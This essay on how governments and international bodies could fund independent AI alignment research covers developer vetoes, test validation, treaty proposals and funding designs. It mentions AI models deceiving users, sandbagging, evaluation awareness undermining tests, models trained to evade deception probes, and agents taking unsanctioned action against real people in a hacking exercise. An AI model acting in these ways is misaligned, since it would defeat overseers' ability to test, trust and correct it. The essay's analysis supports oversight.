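A developer can steer research by choosing which studies to support, even if it never interferes with their results. It might give a university free use of a model to study how to make it more helpful, but refuse access for a study of whether it deceives people. No single refusal would look like censorship, but over several years much more evidence would accumulate on the subjects developers preferred.

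An alignment fund could, like HEI, use separate committees to choose and review studies. It could also publish every question that developers, officials and outside researchers proposed, with the reasons for any it rejected. Outsiders could then see which subjects the sponsors had discouraged. The fund could reserve part of its budget for questions that developers had opposed.

Studies should disclose what their funders did as well as who they were. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 statin trials, of which 95 disclosed industry funding. Only 20 of these 95 explained what the sponsor had done, and in 19 of those 20 the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. An alignment study should state who chose the question and the model version, who ran the code, and who could ask for changes.

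Medical researchers also register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* warns that even with such registries, bias may remain in the design, the choice of subjects and the analysis. Similarly, in the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in about 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company can still register a question that it expects to have a favourable answer, so the design needs independent review as well.

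Registration is more awkward for AI because a developer could train its model on a published test. Researchers can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code calculated from its full text. Nobody can work out the test scenarios from the code, but once the researchers release the scenarios, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

### Who can stop publication

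If a developer can veto publication, the published evidence can be misleading even if every study is honest. Suppose a model deceives people in 2% of cases, and ten teams each test it 100 times. Each team has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no deception, and the chance that at least one of the ten sees none is about 76%. The developer could then block every report that found deception and publish only those that found none.

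Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review, but it redacted much of the key evidence from METR's separate assessment of AI research at the company. The redactions may have been reasonable, but it is a problem that the company under review decided what the public could see.

The NRC also lets companies protect trade secrets, but a company normally has to submit a sworn statement explaining why the information should be withheld, and the NRC decides whether to accept it. An AI institute could similarly give the developer perhaps 30 days to ask for redactions on security or commercial grounds, with an official outside the research team making the decision. Independent reviewers would see the full version, and the public version would mark each redaction and give the reason for it. The developer could not remove a conclusion or a failure rate just because it looked bad.

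Researchers also need the right to publish when they find nothing, as HEI's researchers can. If a grant pays for a deception probe that turns out not to work, the next team should know. Researchers may need to delay publishing the method, because a developer could use a detailed report to train a model that evades the probe, but they can publish the result immediately.

### Governments that want the industry to grow

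Independence from developers is not enough if the government funding the research shares their interests. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the British AI minister told Parliament that AI could drive "a new era of economic growth" and that the government was determined to seize the opportunity. The minister also promised action on dangerous AI agents, and both aims are legitimate. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that the government has focused on the growth benefits, though it has also taken important steps on some risks, especially in national security.

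The institute's independence is most at risk when a finding is inconvenient for both the government and a developer. If the institute discovered that a test used to approve a model for the health service does not detect deception, the developer would lose a contract and the minister would have to explain a mistake. Congress dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power by creating a separate agency. A smaller step for Britain would be to give the institute a multi-year budget and a legal right to publish research without a minister's approval.

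### Regulators that like their own tests

A regulator's past decisions can also compromise its independence. Officials who have spent £10 million on a deception test and told ministers that it works will find it hard to admit that a new model can evade it. Publishing a test's software helps because outsiders can then propose alternatives, as they did with the CiPA heart model.

The office that pays for a test should therefore not also qualify it. The qualifying office could compare the test with cheaper alternatives on models whose flaws neither team knows about. It could also pay outsiders to try to break the test, and pay them the same whether they succeed or fail so they have no reason to exaggerate. Developers should be allowed to take part, since they have the strongest motive to expose a bad test that counts against them. But they have little reason to expose a test that is too easy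 to pass, so the regulator would need other people for that.

### What strict separation would cost

The simplest rule, barring everyone with links to developers from publicly funded research, would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject. Anthropic employees ran the best-known auditing game, and OpenAI employees produced some of the most useful evidence on how models behave in tests and in real use. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists over-reliance on industry as a weakness of the FDA's approach, but says regulators sometimes need industry's expertise in new areas. It recommends building a group of academic and government experts, which will take years.

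Separation can also slow research down, as HEI's long negotiation over health data showed. A government could agree on a standard contract with each developer in advance, covering access, security and publication, so that researchers do not have to negotiate new terms for every study.

The most useful safeguards allow developers and researchers to work together. A developer's engineers can explain a model and help researchers install a probe, while the researchers register their plan, run the code and keep the raw data. Reviewers with no stake in the study can then check the work, and the regulator can decide what the results mean. These safeguards don't take much time or exclude many experts.

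A few rules should stay strict even if they exclude some experts. Nobody who works for a developer or holds its shares should help choose or review a study that concerns it, and the developer should not be able to veto the findings. Of the five routes, access is the hardest to protect, because researchers cannot replace a model that its owner withholds.

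## Whether an international body or national institutes should fund the research

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments have little legal power over the companies whose models they want to study. If these governments did the research together, they could split the cost and perhaps bargain jointly for access to the models. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, from a large joint laboratory to a treaty that would ban the biggest training runs. In November 2026, Britain and the head of the United Nations each called for international cooperation on AI safety, and either effort could become a source of funding.

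### A joint laboratory

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was an early advocate of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he thought it would share its results worldwide, employ scientists from many disciplines and have enough money for ambitious basic research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several versions of the idea, including a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. Projects like CERN have fixed costs too high for any university, and for some countries, to pay alone. Research on alignment tests is cheaper. CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while many useful studies of existing models would cost a few million.

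Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four possible bodies. Ho worked at Google DeepMind, and the other authors included academics and people at OpenAI. A Commission on Frontier AI would summarise what experts agree on, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI. An AI Safety Project would do research with its own engineers and computing power, using models it got through agreements with developers.

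Ho and colleagues argued that safety research is a public good and so may be underfunded by default. They hoped that a prestigious project would attract scientists from other work. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, with other countries joining later so that its findings would be influential around the world.

They saw two main problems with a joint project. Researchers with access to a model might copy it or learn how to reproduce it, so developers might refuse to share. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how models are made. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that leading companies might do less safety research of their own if a joint project did it for them. Both works suggest that company researchers could hold a second post at the project.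 They could run studies but should not choose or review any that concern their employer.

Ho and colleagues thought access might be manageable because many tests need only the kind of access that developers sell to customers. Interpretability research needs a model's weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model. Relying on an older model looks less reassuring than it did in 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 reacted to being told about a test quite differently from Fable 5.1, so findings on last year's model may not apply to this year's. Ho and colleagues left open whether a joint project would be the best way to do the research.

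### Treaties that limit training

Some researchers want governments to stop the largest training runs until someone has solved alignment. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

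The proposed agreement would measure training runs by their total number of calculations, or FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

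The halt could last for decades, so the plan depends on alignment research continuing. Scher and colleagues say they would restrict only research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A study of whether a deception test works on existing models should therefore stay legal, though a university that needed more than 16 chips would have to work in a monitored facility. Training a large new model organism would break the limit unless the coalition made an exception. Without an exception, researchers would have to learn about large models mainly from small or old ones, and nobody yet knows how well such findings apply.

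*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's own rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train the most advanced models together. This would give governments access to those models, but the partnership building them would have an interest in finding them safe, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors. Building these institutions could take years or decades, although the paper argues that countries can do it in small steps and have already taken the first ones.

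### An agreed list of questions

Scientists from rival countries and companies have already agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), had contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office.

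Casper and colleagues call for more public and private money for safety research. They also agree that the science of measuring propensities is immature and that evaluation awareness has already undermined some tests. They base their case for cooperation on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share with little harm to their own interests. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. Casper and colleagues include risk thresholds, some evaluations and some verification methods in this category.

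They also want secure systems for "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the test. That could stop a developer from recording the questions and training on them. They say such systems are possible, but engineers still have to build them and get developers to use them.

The document does not commit anyone to spend money, and an employee's name on it does not bind the employer. Agreeing on research questions is also much easier than handing over a model. Still, an international fund could start from the document's questions instead of spending its first year arguing about priorities.

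### Two openings in November 2026

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He has also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027, but Barker (2026) doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable, in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

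The British government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, although some in Parliament want stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The British institute may therefore have no legal right to test models during the talks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. That support will be difficult to secure. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

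At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, 2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, Xinhua, 2026).

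The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. In July the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel gives governments a shared account of the evidence, but others have to produce it. Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to take up the proposal. Many poorer countries have a different priority. Participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of computing power, and these countries might want something similar in return for supporting a research fund.

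As described so far, neither initiative includes a fund for alignment research, but a testing regime needs tests that work. The G20 could agree that whenever its standards require a propensity test, members will pay for a study of whether the test predicts real behaviour.

### Four designs

Governments could create an international fund with its own laboratory, staff and computers, or pay a small international office to choose questions and commission the work from universities and institutes. More loosely, countries could keep control of their own money but commit to dividing up the studies and sharing the results. Each country could also run its own programme without coordinating with others. The table gives rough judgements about each option.

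| Design | Cost | Speed | Model access | Secrecy | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International laboratory | Highest, because it needs new staff and computers | Years to set up, then fairly fast | Good if a treaty guarantees it, otherwise voluntary | Hardest, because people from rival countries work side by side | Highest, if the United States and China both join |
| International commissioning office | Price of the studies plus a small staff | Perhaps a year or two to set up | Depends on what each contractor can get | Manageable, because contractors need not see each other's models | High, if members trust how it picks contractors |
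| Pooled national programmes | Lowest for each country | Can start within months | Whatever the members have between them | Each country guards its own secrets | Moderate outside the group |
| Separate national programmes | Countries pay for the same work several times | Fastest to start | Good only in countries with developers or strong laws | Easiest | Low abroad |

### One deception test under each design

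Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its current one. An authority will approve the run only if the current model, which will help supervise the training, passes a test for deception. The test result is useful only if it also predicts something about the larger model, which does not exist yet.

To check this, researchers could use pairs of models that a developer has already trained. They would test the smaller model in each pair, predict whether the larger one deceives people more than a set rate, and then measure whether it does. If the test gets all *n* pairs right, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

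1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Suppose each developer has three suitable pairs. A country with access to two developers would have six pairs, and the limit on the error rate would be about 39%. With five developers and 15 pairs, the limit would fall to about 18%. An 18% error rate is still high for approving a dangerous training run, but sharing access would cut the limit by more than half.

An international laboratory could study all 15 pairs in one place with the same graders, but governments would first have to create it. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, four years after the founding countries signed its convention. If OpenAI kept releasing flagship models 75 days apart, it would release about 19 in four years. Staffing the laboratory would also be difficult, because American developers would be reluctant to give it their models' weights if it employed Chinese researchers, but China might reject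 its findings if it did not.

A commissioning office could avoid some of this by hiring an American team to test American models and a Chinese team to test Chinese ones. Both teams would use the same protocol, and both would also test the same downloadable model to check whether their methods gave the same results. They would exchange scores and grading code but not weights. When the IAEA compared computer codes for modelling nuclear fuel, participants similarly had to share only their predictions. However, each team would rely on its own government and companies for access, and each side would have to trust that the other's team had tested the real model.

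If four countries each run a £10 million study alone, they spend £40 million. If they run it once together and coordination adds a fifth to the price, they spend £12 million, or £3 million each. The safety institutes have already run joint tests, so they could probably begin within months and might have early results before the Manchester summit. But a group without the United States would lack most of the pairs, and an American request could again interrupt its members' access.

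The United States could act fastest on its own because most of the developers are there. Other governments would then have to trust its conclusion, and the US testing centre has not published a report on a model since June. If Britain acted alone, it would have only the pairs that companies chose to give it.

Pooling national programmes therefore seems the best way to start, because it needs no treaty and uses staff who already know the work. A commissioning office would be worth adding if the G20 countries, or even just the United States and China, agreed on common tests. The case for a laboratory is weaker, because the scarcest resource is access to models, which a new building would not provide.

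### Objections to public funding

Private funders already have a lot of money for alignment research. Coefficient Giving's promise to Resolution alone is several times the size of the Alignment Project. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million more for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for instance as independent evaluators or neutral verifiers of agreements. If charities would have paid for £6 million of a £10 million public programme anyway, the government adds only £4 million of research, unless the charities spend what they save on other alignment work. Governments therefore have a good reason to avoid subjects that are already popular with donors. But donors may not pay to validate the particular test that an official has to rely on, and many of the largest donors will have wealth that depends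 on AI companies.

Public science may also be too slow. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that if AI systems do more of the research, progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Public researchers can use AI systems too, but they need money to do so. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports from the institute's letter to Burnham that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. An institute that budgets mainly for salaries will fall behind. Even with enough agents, researchers would still have to wait to see how a model behaves in a month of real use. Slowness is a strong objection to a new international laboratory, but a weaker one to giving existing institutes more money.

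Some safety research could make AI more capable. For example, the extra training that exposed hidden abilities in the British sandbagging game also improved some of the honest models. Public laboratories can also cause accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that in the July 2026 hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A funder can reduce these risks by reviewing containment plans and delaying publication of methods that would mainly help developers build stronger models. Most validation studies only measure existing models, so they are among the safer kinds of research to fund.

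Rivals may also refuse to share. The Singapore meetings are weak evidence against this, because nobody there had to give up a model. The test-ban seismologists' experience is better evidence, since the two superpowers eventually let each other measure their bomb tests. But this took three decades of argument, and a bomb's yield revealed less of commercial value than a model's weights would. Any plan that needs American and Chinese researchers to examine each other's newest models will probably fail, but a plan to exchange test results and grading code has a better chance.

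An official grant could also make a bad test look good. A developer could advertise that its model had passed a deception test funded by 20 governments, even if researchers had barely begun to check the test. International funding makes this worse, because more officials would be embarrassed if the test turned out not to work. The funder could forbid developers to cite a test as evidence of safety until a separate body has qualified it. It could also fund two competing tests from the start, so that it could drop one without admitting that the whole programme had failed.

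### The case against approvals altogether

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that governments should not require approval for AI models. The essay responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its example is beta blockers, a type of heart medicine. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to these and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

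The general argument is that officials get the blame when an approved product hurts someone, but hardly anyone notices the people who suffer because a product arrived late. The essay adds that large companies can survive a long review better than start-ups, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

These are serious drawbacks, though one of the comparisons is misleading. The essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Most of those years go on research and trials, and the FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application. That would still be far too long for an AI model. The risks also differ, since a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model that escapes control could harm people who never chose to use it.

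The essay opposes approvals but accepts voluntary testing and work on standards, so its position is compatible with public research on tests. Better tests could even reduce the delays it criticizes, because a regulator that cannot tell a dangerous product from a safe one tends to ask for more studies, as the FDA did with the 20,000-patient liver study.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing because, they argue, nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, so an approval would not make a dangerous model safe. Their case for a complete halt would be weaker if a deception test reliably predicted the behaviour of larger models. If every such test failed, approving models on the basis of tests would be much harder to defend.

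### Does the approving body have to pay?

The arguments for public money do not establish that the authority that approves training runs should spend it. Developers will underfund shared tests whoever approves the runs, and a science ministry, an international fund or an independent institute could pay for the tests instead.

The approving body knows best which decision the test must support, and it may have the legal power to demand models and records. But it may come to favor a test it has relied on, and urgent applications can use up its research budget.

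A sensible division would let the body that approves training runs choose many of the questions and run a modest programme to check developers' results. Another public funder would pay for new methods and for attempts to prove the existing ones wrong. This is roughly how the FDA and the NIH shared the cost of regulatory science, although the FDA's share was probably too small. Most countries have no body that approves training runs, so for now an institute without that power has to do the research. Countries should not delay funding it until they have decided who will approve training runs.

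### Should approvals wait for the research?

If an authority relies on a test that nobody has validated, it may badly misjudge the risk. Suppose 10% of the models that developers submit are dangerously deceptive. Officials believe their test catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The chance that a model that passes is deceptive would then be

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

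If the test really catches only 60%, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 4.7%

The officials would approve models nearly eight times as likely to be deceptive as the officials think. Developers might also relax other precautions because the model had passed. A training run could cause some of the harm before release, since OpenAI's models had already misbehaved severely during development.

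Waiting has its own risks. If validation took two years, people would go without any benefits from the roughly ten flagship models a developer could have released in that time. A country that waits alone may also gain little safety. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Guterres warned in September that isolated pauses that nobody can verify will not solve the problem, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A complete halt would also slow some of the research, because researchers can't test a prediction about a larger model unless someone trains it.

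Casper and colleagues describe a more general form of this choice, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but people who wait for clear evidence may neglect a real danger.

When the NRC lacked evidence, it licensed reactors under pessimistic assumptions and relaxed them as the research came in. An AI authority could do something similar by letting an unvalidated test count against a model but not in its favour. If a model lies to its user in a realistic test, officials have seen it deceive someone and can reasonably stop the training run until the developer explains why. If it passes, they have learned much less, so approval should rest on other evidence, such as evidence that the planned model will be too limited to cause a catastrophe or that the developer can contain it during training.

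The authority could also limit how much larger each training run is than the last model with a good record. Two threefold increases reach nearly the same size as one tenfold increase, and they give researchers an extra model to check their predictions against. Developers would lose some time between the steps, but less than if they had to wait for a complete validation study.

This approach fails if a planned model would be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and its developer could not be confident of containing it. Approval would then depend almost entirely on evidence of alignment. The British institute's directors told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. Developers should wait for the research before training such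 a model, even though a rival country might not wait.
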